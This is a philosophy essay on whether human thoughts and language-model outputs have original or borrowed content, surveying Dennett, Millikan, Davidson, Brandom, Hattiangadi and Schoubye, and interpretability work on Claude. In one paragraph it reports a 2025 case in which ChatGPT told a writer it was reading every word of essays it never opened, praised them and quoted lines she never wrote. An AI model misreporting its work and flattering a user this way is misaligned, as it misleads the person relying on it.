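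These are good replies to the claim that hearts have no functions, but Searle doesn't need that claim. He could grant that hearts are for pumping blood and still deny that natural selection has any beliefs or desires about blood. Ruth Millikan, one of Dennett's allies, takes a position close to this in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000). She agrees with Dennett that natural selection gives organisms real purposes and helps determine what their thoughts are about. But she points out that "no one supposes that Nature anywhere represents her purposes", and that nothing in the process resembles belief or inference. We could say that Nature wanted an animal to see, believed that certain optical principles would let it see, and therefore made an eye. But we could say the same kind of thing about every trait of every organism, and it would add nothing to the observation that eyes are for seeing.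 Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, similarly complains that Mother Nature's "beliefs" explain nothing, because she simply does what she "desires".

Millikan thinks biologists need only the design stance, which means predicting that a thing will do what it was designed to do. We take this stance when we expect a smoke alarm to go off in a smoky room, even if we don't know what is inside it. A tortoise's habit of pulling its head into its shell is also very well designed, though the tortoise isn't very intelligent and no intelligent being had to think of the habit.

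Her account also makes human thoughts more definite than Dennett's does. She doesn't think the frog's signal means "small dark speck", because a thing's being small and dark never fed a frog. Whether the signal means "fly" or "food" may be vague, but that vagueness doesn't spread to everything else the animal represents. Similarly, if we confuse identical twins, we have one muddled thought about two people, but that doesn't make all our thoughts muddled.

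Derived intentionality has to come from something that already has intentionality. If Millikan is right, human content depends on a history of natural selection, which has no content, so human intentionality is original. The philosopher Foss reaches a similar conclusion, turning Dennett's phrase around to argue that we are the Unmeant Meaners.

Dennett might stand by his 1987 claim, which Nanay also quotes, that the intentionality of natural selection is "just as real" as ours and only harder to notice because it works so slowly and on such a large scale. But Millikan gives other reasons for doubting it. And if natural selection does have real intentionality that it didn't get from anything else, then original intentionality exists, and Dennett has only moved it from people to the process that made them.

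### Which conclusion does Dennett want?

Adams and Aizawa find four different conclusions in Dennett's 1990 essay:

1. People do not have original intentionality.
2. People do have intentionality, but it is only derived.
3. The line between the original and the derived kind is not a real one.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

They argue that he fails to establish any of these for the contents of thoughts. It is also hard to hold all four at once. If genes are the Unmeant Meaners, the first two could be true, but the fourth would be false, because genes would have original intentionality. If there is no distinction, as the third says, it is unclear what "only derived" could mean in the second. The first does not imply the second, because something with no intentionality at all, such as an iceberg, also lacks original intentionality.

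The 1995 book fits best with a weaker version of the third conclusion. In this version, the states of people, frogs and machines all get their content from their functions, and people have no special kind of content that a machine couldn't have. People, frogs and machines can still differ in important ways, and Dennett needs them to. He says that a simple survival machine, such as a plant, never achieves the self-control of the robot, which can revise its own goals in light of what happens to it.

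The philosopher Beisecker thinks this leaves room for original intentionality. In his view, Dennett is right that no gulf separates thinkers from the rest of nature, but too quick to reject original intentionality as well. Beisecker thinks we can keep the notion without any mystery if we clarify what we mean by it. This seems right as far as the definition goes. Beliefs have original intentionality if their intentionality isn't borrowed, and that could be true even if they evolved by small steps from states with no content.

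### Is natural selection enough of a designer?

Nanay objects to Dennett's comparison on biological grounds. If human intentionality is derived from natural selection, then selection must at least help to explain it, as a programmer's work helps to explain what a program does. But some philosophers of biology, most prominently Elliott Sober, deny that selection can explain why an organism has the traits it has, saying that selection only eliminates organisms. Suppose a mutation gives a girl sharper eyesight than her brother. He dies young because he sees poorly, and she has a daughter who inherits her eyesight. The mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter sees well. Her uncle's death seems irrelevant, since she would have had the same eyesight if he had lived.

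Sober also argues that selection explains facts about populations, not individuals. Nanay doesn't press this point, because Dennett only has to explain why humans in general have intentionality, not why you or I do. He takes the point about elimination more seriously. The philosopher Karen Neander has replied that this point fails when selection is cumulative, that is, when changes build up from one generation to the next. Her reply is plausible for complicated organs. No single mutation produces an eye, and by removing the animals that see worst, selection affects which animals are around to have the next useful mutation. Nanay has himself argued against Sober, but his complaint is that Dennett's argument takes for granted one side of an unresolved dispute.

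Nanay's second objection would apply even if Neander were right. Selection may help explain human intentionality, but many things help explain a fact without the fact being derived from them. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. He thinks that calling a computer's intentionality derived means that the programmer's work is enough by itself to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Similarly, the fact that someone designed corkscrews to open bottles is enough to explain why a particular corkscrew is for opening bottles, even if it is broken.

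Natural selection doesn't fit this pattern so neatly. It acted on your ancestors' hearts and not on yours. Their history can explain what your heart is for only if your heart is the same type of thing as theirs, so we need to know what makes two organs the same type. Nanay considers three answers:

- They have the same function. But function is what we were trying to explain, so this is circular.
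- They have the same shape and structure. But a malformed heart is still a heart, and a fish's heart has one auricle while an amphibian's has two.
- They come from the same ancestral organ by way of copied genes. But an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related in this way, and they are different types of organ.

We could fix the third answer by counting only recent ancestors. Nanay replies that we can't say how recent they must be without looking at when the organ began to be selected for something new, which relies on function again.

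This last step is open to doubt. We can find out what natural selection favoured in the eagle's recent ancestors without first assuming what this eagle's wing is for, so the explanation isn't obviously circular. We could also class both the wing and the foreleg as forelimbs, which have had different functions at different times. And if the objection worked, it would count against explaining the function of hearts by natural selection as much as the function of minds, which many biologists and philosophers would find hard to believe. Nanay's point about the shirt is better, because it doesn't depend on any theory of organs. Dennett needs a stronger connection between selection and human thought than that selection helps to explain thought.

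### Causal and constitutive dependence

The stronger connection is constitutive dependence. The content of human thoughts would have to depend on natural selection in the way the meaning of a French sentence depends on French speakers. It would not be enough for natural selection to have caused the thoughts, as a teacher causes a pupil's belief.

Steps 1 and 2 of Dennett's argument require constitutive dependence, which they have. The purpose for which the Panamanian owners chose the machine partly constitutes the state's being about balboas. If they had chosen the same machine to collect American quarters from tourists, the same state would have been about quarters.

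Step 4 needs only causal dependence, and evolutionary biology supplies it. Without natural selection there would be no human minds.

Makers may not matter in step 3 the way they do in the first two steps, though it looks like an extension of them. Suppose the robot has spent a century avoiding a rival near a certain dam. The sleeper's plans explain why the robot exists and why it protects itself. If we then discovered that the sleeper never wanted to reach 2401 and built the robot for some other reason, we would have no reason to conclude that the robot had been tracking something other than its rival. If the robot's state is about the rival at all, that seems to depend on the sleeper only causally. Searle would say that the state isn't about anything unless someone interprets it, but then he can't appeal to the sleeper's purposes to explain why.

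Steps 5 and 6 are the hardest to defend because they require human thoughts to depend constitutively on natural selection. Dennett could get this dependence from Millikan's theory, which holds that what a mental state represents consists partly in what selection or learning favoured it for. Searle rejects any theory of this sort because he thinks content comes from the brain's current causal powers. But even if Millikan is right, it doesn't follow that human content is borrowed, because natural selection has no thoughts, unlike the people on whom the vending machine's state constitutively depends.

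Dennett's remark about habits complicates the contrast a little. If the Panamanians can give the machine a new function without ever thinking about what it detects, then perhaps its content doesn't come from their thoughts either, and the vending machine is more like the frog than it first seemed. Dennett would welcome this, but it would support only the view that some artifacts don't borrow their content, not the view that people borrow theirs.

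### What follows for machines

If "derived" just means that the content came from an earlier process of design, then people, survival robots and language models all have derived content if they have any, and calling a language model's content derived is no criticism. Depending on human writers would no more prevent the model from having thoughts of its own than depending on her genes prevents a person from having hers.

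If "derived" means borrowed in the constitutive sense, a machine's origin doesn't settle whether its content is derived. Engineers made the language model for a purpose, but the sleeper also made the robot for a purpose. Anyone who thinks the model has only borrowed content has to show that this content consists partly in facts about people. Nanay's stricter test leads to the same question, because he calls a computer's intentionality derived only if the programmer's work is enough to explain it. In 2006 he thought it was becoming more promising to deny that the programmer's work is enough, since the more successful AI systems of the previous twenty years could acquire abilities that nobody had built in. He concluded that philosophers would have to study how the systems worked, and that Dennett's argument didn't allow them to avoid doing so.

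If there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, we should ask instead how much a machine can do. Dennett would credit the robot with real intentionality because it is deeply involved with its surroundings and can protect and control itself. He doesn't say the same of the two databases in his fable, which he calls "boxes of truths" and compares to thermostats. He also rejects Dretske's suggestion that an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning but couldn't have it when new, because he thinks it is a mistake to look for an exact starting point.

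But content must have started somewhere. If every state with content derives it from something that already has content, then a shopping list derives its content from the shopper, the shopper from her genes, and the genes from something earlier still. This chain can't go on forever, because life has existed for only a few billion years. It could end with genes that have content of their own, but then some intentionality is original, and it belongs to molecules. Or it could end with things that have no content, as Dennett argues in 1995 when he describes real meaning as a product of processes that were originally meaningless.

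That answer is reasonable, but it no longer describes borrowing. The first meaningful states can't have got their content from earlier meaningful states, since there weren't any. This remains a problem even if meaning emerged gradually, without a clear first case. There may have been no first rich person either, but it doesn't follow that all wealth is borrowed. So if anything has content, some content is original in the sense defined here, and all content can be derived only if "derived" means something weaker than "borrowed".

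Searle and Dennett could both accept that content first arose without being borrowed from anything that already had it. Searle would say that this required the right kind of biological material, and Dennett that it required the right kind of functions, whatever material carried them out. We can't determine from the regress which of them is right, or therefore whether people are the only things today with content of their own. But if natural selection could produce such content without having any thoughts itself, we can't rule out that training could too merely because the training procedure doesn't understand anything.

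## Does human thought get its content from public language?

Unlike natural selection, the language a child grows up with has content that her thoughts could borrow. Some philosophers hold that people can think about things only because they share a language with others. If so, the content of a person's thoughts depends constitutively on her community, somewhat as the meaning of a French sentence depends on French speakers. Their opponents hold that words mean something only because people already have thoughts to express. Studies of animals and infants make it hard to believe that all contentful thought requires language. But some human thoughts, such as the thought that the rent is due, probably depend on public practices, and much of what chatbots write is about such subjects.

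### Sellars's story of Jones

The American philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Wilfrid Sellars argued about this question in letters in 1956. Chisholm held that thoughts would be about things even if there were no sentences, but that sentences would not be about anything without thoughts. His later paper *The Primacy of the Intentional* gives the example of the German word "Pferd", which refers to horses insofar as people use it to express thoughts about horses.

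Sellars agreed that speech expresses thoughts, but he denied that we have to mention thoughts to explain what a word means. On his view, someone who says that "Pferd" means horse is telling English speakers that the word has the same role in German as "horse" has in English.

His essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", from the same year, contains a story about how people might have acquired the idea of a thought. He imagines ancestors who talk only about public objects and observable behaviour. They can say what each other's remarks mean and whether those remarks are true, but they have no words for thoughts. A genius called Jones notices that his neighbours behave intelligently even when they are silent. He suggests that speech is the last stage of a process that begins with something like speech inside the person. On his theory, when a hungry man says "Here is something to eat"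 and eats it, the inner remark makes him eat, and it would have done so even if he had kept quiet.

Jones models these inner episodes on speech, so he can describe them, like speech, as meaning something or being about something. He doesn't take the model literally. He adds that no hidden tongue is wagging and that inner speech makes no sound, just as physicists pictured a gas as a crowd of tiny balls without supposing that the balls had colours.

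Sellars's story gives us a reason to believe that our idea of a thought's being about something comes from our idea of a remark's meaning something. It doesn't show that the thoughts themselves got their content from remarks. Molecules were colliding long before anyone had a theory of gases, and if Jones is right, his neighbours were likewise thinking before he had a word for it. Chisholm could accept the whole story and still say that the ancestors' remarks had meaning because of the thoughts behind them.

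### Davidson on belief and error

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made a stronger claim in "Thought and Talk" (1975), which is that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have beliefs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief.
2. It can't have the concept of belief unless it understands that a belief can be false.
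3. It can't understand this unless it interprets the speech of others.
4. So a creature that doesn't interpret speech has no beliefs.

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson supports the first two steps with an example about surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find nothing. He says you are surprised because you notice that your belief was false, and you couldn't notice that without some idea of what a belief is. A dog that finds its bowl empty can be startled, but Davidson would not call this surprise. Critics reply that the dog can be surprised because it expected food and found none, without also thinking about its own expectation.

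Davidson has another reason for doubting that dogs have beliefs. Suppose a dog chases a cat, the cat runs up an oak, and the dog barks at the maple next to it. We naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in that tree, but it is unclear whether the dog believes that the cat is in a maple or in the tallest tree in the garden. A person's other beliefs about trees would help to answer this, and the dog seems to have hardly any. This may show only that English describes dogs' thoughts poorly, since the dog's belief could be about that tree even if no English description captures how the dog thinks of it.

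Step 3 is also open to doubt. People often have to make sense of others' mistakes, as when someone walks past a lawn sprinkler and says it is raining, but it is less clear why a solitary creature couldn't learn about error from its own failures. In later essays, including "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson answered that one creature's reactions don't settle what it is reacting to. When a child sees a cow, light reaches her eye, and her reaction could be to the light or to the cow. If a second person reacts to the same cow, and the two react to each other, their reactions share the cow as a cause, which helps to rule out the light in the child's eye. But their reactions also share the cow's skin as a cause, so the method doesn't single out the cow.

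Davidson held that neither thought nor language could be fully explained without the other, and he did not think that language came first. If he is right, a child acquires both together, and it would be misleading to say that either borrows its content from the other.

### Brandom on commitments and entitlements

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who built on Sellars's work, gave the most detailed social account of content in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He thinks that to assert something is to take on a commitment. If a fishmonger says the fish on the slab is cod, she commits herself to its being a sea fish, and she is no longer entitled to say it is trout. If a customer asks how she knows, she owes him an answer. If she has one, he is entitled to repeat the claim and refer any doubters to her. Each keeps score of what the other is committed and entitled to.

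According to Brandom, the content of the fishmonger's claim consists in its place in this practice: what would entitle her to it, what follows from it and what it rules out. He contrasts people with a parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it hasn't claimed anything, because it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green". For Brandom, a belief is the sort of commitment a person could take on by asserting something.

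A common objection to social accounts of meaning is that a whole community can be wrong. Doctors once agreed that stress and diet caused most stomach ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. If the correct use of words were whatever the community accepts, the doctors could not have been mistaken. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* presses this objection and quotes Haugeland, who called it a "fatal flaw" in any account of objectivity to leave no room for everyone to be consistently wrong. Brandom answers that the community's agreement doesn't settle what is correct. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what other people believe from what she takes to be true, and she can do this for everyone else at once, or for her own past beliefs. This explains how someone can say that everybody was wrong, but it is less clear that it explains what makes her right, since other scorekeepers can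 assess her view in the same way.

### Haugeland's three bases

Haugeland's "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990) sorts theories like these by assigning them to bases on a baseball field, a scheme Veit explains in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* (2022). The neo-Cartesians, on first base, say that content begins in individual minds and that words get their content from thoughts. They distinguish thoughts from the inert words on a page by the way one thought leads to another.

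Neo-behaviourists such as Dennett credit a thing with beliefs whenever the intentional stance works well on it. This test seems too permissive. As Haugeland observed, we could say that a mousetrap wants to kill a mouse, believes that snapping will kill it and believes that a mouse is within reach.

Haugeland counted Sellars, Brandom and himself among the neo-pragmatists, who say that original intentionality belongs to a community's way of life. He admitted that this leaves out "any animals, (asocial) robots, or even isolated (unsocialized) human beings". On this view, even an ordinary person's thoughts would be partly derived, like the child's belief about the barrister. But her relation to her community would be more like a voter's to an election than a note's to its writer, because she doesn't control the community's way of life but it is made up of what people like her do.

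### Why learning a language seems to require thought

Grice and Searle explain the meaning of speech by what speakers intend, so they assume that speakers already have intentions with content. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who thought that people think in an inner code, argued that thought has to have content before language can. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he pointed out that a child who is learning the word "dog" has to work out what it applies to. She may guess that it applies to all furry animals, hear someone call a cat something else, and then guess that it applies only to dogs. To make and test these guesses she must already be able to think about dogs and furry animals, so she can't have got that ability from learning the word.

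If Fodor is right, philosophers have to explain how thoughts can have content without help from language. Speaks quotes his remark that "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else", and lists several proposals for what that could be. Robert Stalnaker suggested that a state is about what would cause it in ideal conditions, and Fred Dretske suggested that it is about what it correlated with while the creature was learning. Millikan appealed to biological function. None of these proposals mentions language, so if any of them works, a creature that can't speak may still have thoughts.

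But Fodor's argument may prove too much, because it also implies that nobody could learn the word "carburettor" without already being able to think about carburettors, or at least about the parts of that idea. Fodor accepted that a great many concepts are innate, but most philosophers did not. Sellars would also reject the assumption that children learn words by guessing. Children don't learn to ride a bicycle by testing hypotheses about balance, and they may learn their first words through similar training, in which adults correct them until they respond as others do.

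A simpler version of the argument avoids this reply. To play hide-and-seek, a child has to recognise the other players, notice that they are hiding and want to find them. Joining a conversation is at least as demanding. If all content comes from taking part in social practices, it is hard to see how anyone could have the abilities needed to begin taking part.

### Directedness without content

Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, try to break this circle by denying that all intentionality has content. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, explain how the proposal is meant to work. Evolution and learning leave an animal ready to respond to certain features of its surroundings. The animal is directed at these features but doesn't represent them as being one way or another, so none of its states is true or false. In a social species,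 adults can also train the young to respond to new things. This lets children who start out with only directedness join in the practices around them, and once they have a language, they acquire thoughts that can be true or false.

Kiverstein and Rietveld agree that some intentionality has no content, but they disagree about where content begins. When the girl on the bicycle leans into a corner, she responds to what the road and the handlebars allow her to do. She can sense that her balance is poor and correct it without judging anything to be true. They think people use the same kind of skill when they do care about truth, as in science or law, so they see one kind of intentionality that takes different forms in different ways of life.

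Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, objects that Hutto and Satne leave no room for a kind of content that cognitive science needs and that does not have to belong to beliefs or desires. A rat's internal map of a maze might be an example. *Evolving Enactivism*, a later defence of the programme, recommends a "relaxed" naturalism that draws on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology and social neuroscience. Researchers in several of these fields routinely describe infants and animals as representing things. This makes the objection harder for Hutto and Satne to answer, because they would have to explain why those descriptions are not literally true.

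The philosopher Alex Rosenberg thinks there is nothing between mere responsiveness and content. If an animal's directedness is more than a reflex, the animal must be able to get things wrong, and he doesn't see how it could do so without representing something falsely. He also thinks full content is impossible. As with Dennett's frog, natural selection and learning can't, in his view, determine whether a brain state means "crow" or "crow or currawong". One part of the brain could interpret another only if the interpreting part already had content, which starts a regress. He concludes that neither thought nor speech is about anything, and that we talk of beliefs because it helps us predict one another.

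Veit defends this conclusion and compares our belief in content to the way an audience can't help attributing thoughts to a ventriloquist's puppet. Veit also argues that the positions at Haugeland's three bases are all attempts to show that science can deal with intentionality without relying on how it seems from the inside. Explaining content away would be one way to show this.

If no sentence is about anything, then "nothing has content" isn't about anything either, and can't be true. Rosenberg acknowledges this objection and thinks he can answer it. Millikan's reply to Dennett also counts against the argument from the two birds, since vagueness about crows and currawongs needn't extend to every other thought.

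### Animals, infants and people with aphasia

Some birds hide food and come back for it later. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let jays hide peanuts and wax worms, which they prefer, in different places. Four hours after hiding the worms, jays that had learned that worms rot searched mainly where they had put them. After 124 hours, they searched mainly where they had put the peanuts, while jays that had never encountered rotten worms still looked for worms. The experimenters had removed the food before the test, so the jays could not have been following the smell.

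These results count against Haugeland's exclusion of animals. They are also difficult for Hutto and Satne, because a jay that knows worms rot behaves differently depending on what it hid, where and how long ago. The simplest explanation is that it keeps a record of all three. Davidson could reply that such a record is not a belief, since the jay has no idea that the record might be wrong. But he would then be conceding that there is content without language, and claiming only that it isn't the content of a belief.

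Wynn (1992), in *Addition and subtraction by human infants*, tested babies of about five months. A baby saw a doll, a screen came up to hide it, and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, babies looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. When the hand had instead taken one of two dolls away, they looked longer if there were still two. Some later attempts to repeat the result failed, though the studies taken together suggest a modest effect. Researchers also disagree over whether the babies were adding or just keeping track of each doll. On either account, they seem to have represented dolls they couldn't see, months before they could say a word. Babies of that age have heard plenty of speech, so the experiment doesn't rule out every influence of language, but it is evidence against the view that only participants in a conversation can represent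 anything.

Evidence from adults who have lost language bears on a different claim, that reasoning requires working grammar. Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men could not reliably tell who had done what to whom in a simple sentence whose subject and object could be swapped, but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. So people don't need working grammar for this sort of reasoning. However, all three men had learned to speak and do arithmetic before their brain damage, and numerals are themselves public symbols. Brandom could say that the men's thoughts had kept the content they acquired when they could talk.

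Some results support a link between language and the idea of error. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned an early form of a new sign language, with few signs for mental states. These adults were worse than younger signers, who had a richer form of the language, at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. About two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better. This fits Davidson's step 3, at least as a claim about what helps people understand mistakes. But it counts against step 1, because these adults ran their own lives and obviously had beliefs, even though they found it hard to reason about other people's false ones.

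This is all consistent with Sellars's claim that we understand thoughts by modeling them on speech, since babies and jays can have thoughts without having a theory of them. It is also consistent with a limited version of Brandom's view, on which some thoughts depend on social practices. A jay may know where it left the worms, but it can't think that the rent is due on Friday. Nobody could think that if rent didn't exist, and rent exists only because people make agreements and hold one another to them.

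### Does a language model take part?

A chatbot can qualify as having content more easily on the social view than on Searle's, because the social view doesn't depend on what the chatbot is made of. Haugeland's exclusion of asocial robots doesn't obviously apply to a chatbot, since nearly all it does is talk to people. On the social view, its content depends on whether it takes part in the practice. By Brandom's standard, a participant makes claims that others can hold it to, withdraws them when it can't defend them, gives reasons when asked, and keeps track of what other speakers have committed themselves to.

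Chatbots do several of these things, at least on the surface. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes a user who asks what Paris is known for and is told about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When she explains that she meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and mentions the town's replica of the tower. Leighton calls the model "norm-sensitive", because it adjusts to the standards of conversation, but denies that it is "norm-responsible". On Leighton's account, a responsible speaker also treats what she says as her own commitment, recognises her errors as her own, understands the reasons she gives as a defence of her claim, and can answer for the consequences.

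Leighton's evidence is that corrections to a model don't last. If a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model agrees, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation. A model that reasons at length before answering may reach opposite conclusions on two occasions without trying to reconcile them. Leighton argues that giving it a memory doesn't help, because it treats its old statements as more text to take into account rather than as claims it has to stand by.

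The failure to remember is weaker evidence than it seems. A man with severe amnesia may also repeat a mistake that someone corrected an hour ago, but he meant what he said both times, and we expect him to be consistent within each conversation. Inconsistency is stronger evidence when the model has access to its earlier statement and still doesn't address the conflict. Researchers can test for this, and a model that reliably detected and resolved such conflicts would meet part of Leighton's standard. Leighton would probably still say that it lacked self-awareness. But Brandom explains commitments by what speakers owe one another, so it isn't obvious that he needs self-awareness as a separate ingredient.

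Accountability is a harder test for the model. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard the case of a man whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. An airline would also have to pay for a clerk's mistake. The clerk, however, would owe her manager an explanation and might lose her colleagues' trust, while it is hard to say what the chatbot could lose.

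Philosophers' and linguists' views on the question range between two extremes. Leighton cites Bender and colleagues, who call language models "stochastic parrots", and Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that the models' outputs are literally meaningless. Murray Shanahan, Shalom Lappin and Jumbly Grindrod credit the models with more linguistic ability, but not with the inner lives of human speakers. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that models such as ChatGPT are full linguistic agents with beliefs and intentions of their own.

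Leighton says that models genuinely participate in linguistic practice, but also compares their outputs to maps and inscriptions, whose content comes from how people use and correct them. A model that participates in this way could have only derived content, which is less than Leighton's middle position may appear to give it. To have content in the way Brandom thinks people do, a model would have to be one of the scorekeepers. Its content would then depend on other speakers, but so would everyone else's, so "borrowed from humans" would no longer distinguish the model from its users.

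A young child is in an intermediate position. Nobody holds a three-year-old to her claim that there is a dragon in the bath, but her parents ask what colour it is, and treating her as a speaker helps her become one. Later they expect her to keep her promises, and she learns to complain when they break theirs. A chatbot can already point out that a user has contradicted herself, which is a form of scorekeeping, but the user doesn't owe the chatbot an explanation.

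## Can a sentence have meaning if nobody intended it?

A chatbot might fail every test for being a speaker and still produce sentences that mean something. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss the reply "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by it. They ask only whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning. Most users would say that it obviously does, but Stone and Stojnić point out that this conflicts with two other claims that many philosophers accept. The following can't all be true:

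1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

An episode from 2025 shows why it is hard to deny that a chatbot's output has meaning. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them stunning without opening the link, told her it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. We want to say that much of what it told her was false, and a statement can be false only if it means something.

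The claim that words need intentions grew out of Grice's theory of what speakers mean, which later philosophers extended to the words themselves. If someone complains about a racket in the closet, David Kaplan would say that her intention determines whether she has used the word for a noise or the word for a piece of sports equipment. Saul Kripke similarly held that someone who learns a name from another speaker must intend to use it with the same reference.

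Stone and Stojnić's case against chatbots having communicative intentions is mostly about training. Engineers train chatbots using a model of raters' preferences. That model may favour certain words or a flattering tone, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey one particular proposition. It also reflects the average preferences of raters who have never met the user, while a communicative intention is about what this user will come to think.

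### Marks on a beach

In "Against Theory" (1982), the American critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand. She assumes that a person wrote it. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving a second stanza below the first. She could decide that the sea is alive, or that Wordsworth is haunting the beach. But if she decides that it was an accident, Knapp and Michaels argue, she should also conclude that the marks only resemble words. According to *What if?*, a response to Michaels, nearly everything he has published since contains a version of the claim that readers are always dealing with an author's intention.

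Critics of language models often say something similar, but *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* points out a difference. The people who called the models "stochastic parrots" treat meaning and intention as two things and complain that the models have separated them, whereas Knapp and Michaels deny that they are two things at all.

Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) uses an ant instead of the wave. The ant crawls across the sand and happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. It has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw him, and Putnam concludes that the line doesn't depict him, however closely it resembles him.

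Both stories show that marks can look like a sentence or a portrait without meaning or depicting anything. But in both, the marks lack an intention as well as any connection with the English language or with Churchill, so we can't tell from the stories which absence matters. The wave would have left the same marks if nobody had ever spoken English, whereas a language model writes "Madrid" after "the capital of Spain is" because many people have written it there.

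We can separate what a sentence means from what its speaker intends by thinking about a man who talks in his sleep. He says that there is a spider on the ceiling, and his wife turns on the light and finds none. As far as anyone can tell, he wasn't trying to inform her. Yet he seems to have produced an English sentence, and a false one, because the words came from the English he had learned.

### Denying that the output is meaningful

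In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept that words need intentions to have meaning and that chatbots have no intentions, so they conclude that chatbots' output is meaningless. They are talking about literal meaning, so on their view the reply about Madrid doesn't even have the derived content of a sentence in a guidebook.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she sees something caught there and takes it for an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that Sita's statement was false. If they are right, what she had in mind helped to determine what "bat" meant, even though every listener understood it the other way.

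Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will assume that Maya was wearing the glasses. If they know that Sita can't see far without hers, they will probably think it was Sita. With a little more background, "her" couldeven refer to the other woman, so that one is wearing the other's glasses. The word "tall" depends on a comparison. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, he is tall for his age but short for a human being, so "Malik is quite tall" can be true or false depending on whom the speaker is comparing him with. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if nothing about a chatbot settles such questions, there is no fact about what its sentence means.

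Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this affects every word, not only ambiguous or context-dependent ones, because any sound or string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give a word its meaning in one of those languages, but something has to connect a particular use of the word with a particular set of conventions. A speaker of British English may say there is something in the boot and mean the back of the car, while a Canadian would mean footwear. They think the speaker's intention decides which English she is speaking, within limits. She can't mean the back of the car if she is in Toronto and has no reason to think her listeners will realise that she does.

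Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply the argument even to "and", which doesn't refer to anything. Some philosophers think a person means *and* by a word if she reasons with it in the right way, for example by concluding that it is raining from "It is raining and it is cold". A chatbot can do that. But an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with an output that is on only when both inputs are on, and nobody thinks the circuit expresses the idea of *and*. They say the pattern amounts to *and* only if the items it joins are already propositions.

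Something probably has to connect a use of a word with a set of conventions, but it is less clear that this must be an intention. For example, a child in Toronto speaks Canadian English because she grew up there, and she may never have heard of any other kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer this, because they don't require speakers to think about conventions. The intentions they require can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and if the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she has implicitly intended to talk about the animal. People, including children, can meet this requirement fairly easily, which makes it more surprising that no language model could.

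### Does "bat" get only one vector?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model can't have even implicit intentions. Before the model processes a text, software cuts it into pieces according to how often letters occur together, without regard to meaning. The model then represents each piece by a vector, a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same vector whether the writer meant an animal or a piece of equipment. The same kind of network can work on proteins or brain scans, so nothing about it marks its vectors as language. Training rewards the model for predicting the next piece of text, so they think the most it could intend is to predict.

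The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. The vector for "bat" then passes through many layers, each of which changes it according to the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić explain how training produces this, using "racket" as their example. A network predicts the words near "racket" more accurately if it gives a higher probability to "serve" in some passages and to "din" in others. Training therefore pushes the vectors for the two kinds of passage apart, although both started from the same numbers. Stone and Stojnić cite work by Coenen and colleagues (2019) and by Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) as strong evidence that language models encode fine-grained senses of words. Both studies used BERT, an older network that fills in gaps in a text, but chatbots adjust their vectors by the same basic mechanism.

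This evidence is about how a network reads an ambiguous word. To find out what a chatbot means by "bat" when it writes the word, if it means anything, we need to know what led it to write it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, to produce its outputs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a simplified copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which are active when a recognisable topic or word appears. They traced which features led to which output, and tested this by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

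In one test, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. One of the "rabbit" lines ended with "a timid hare" instead. This suggests the feature was related to the animal as well as the spelling, though a single line is weak evidence.

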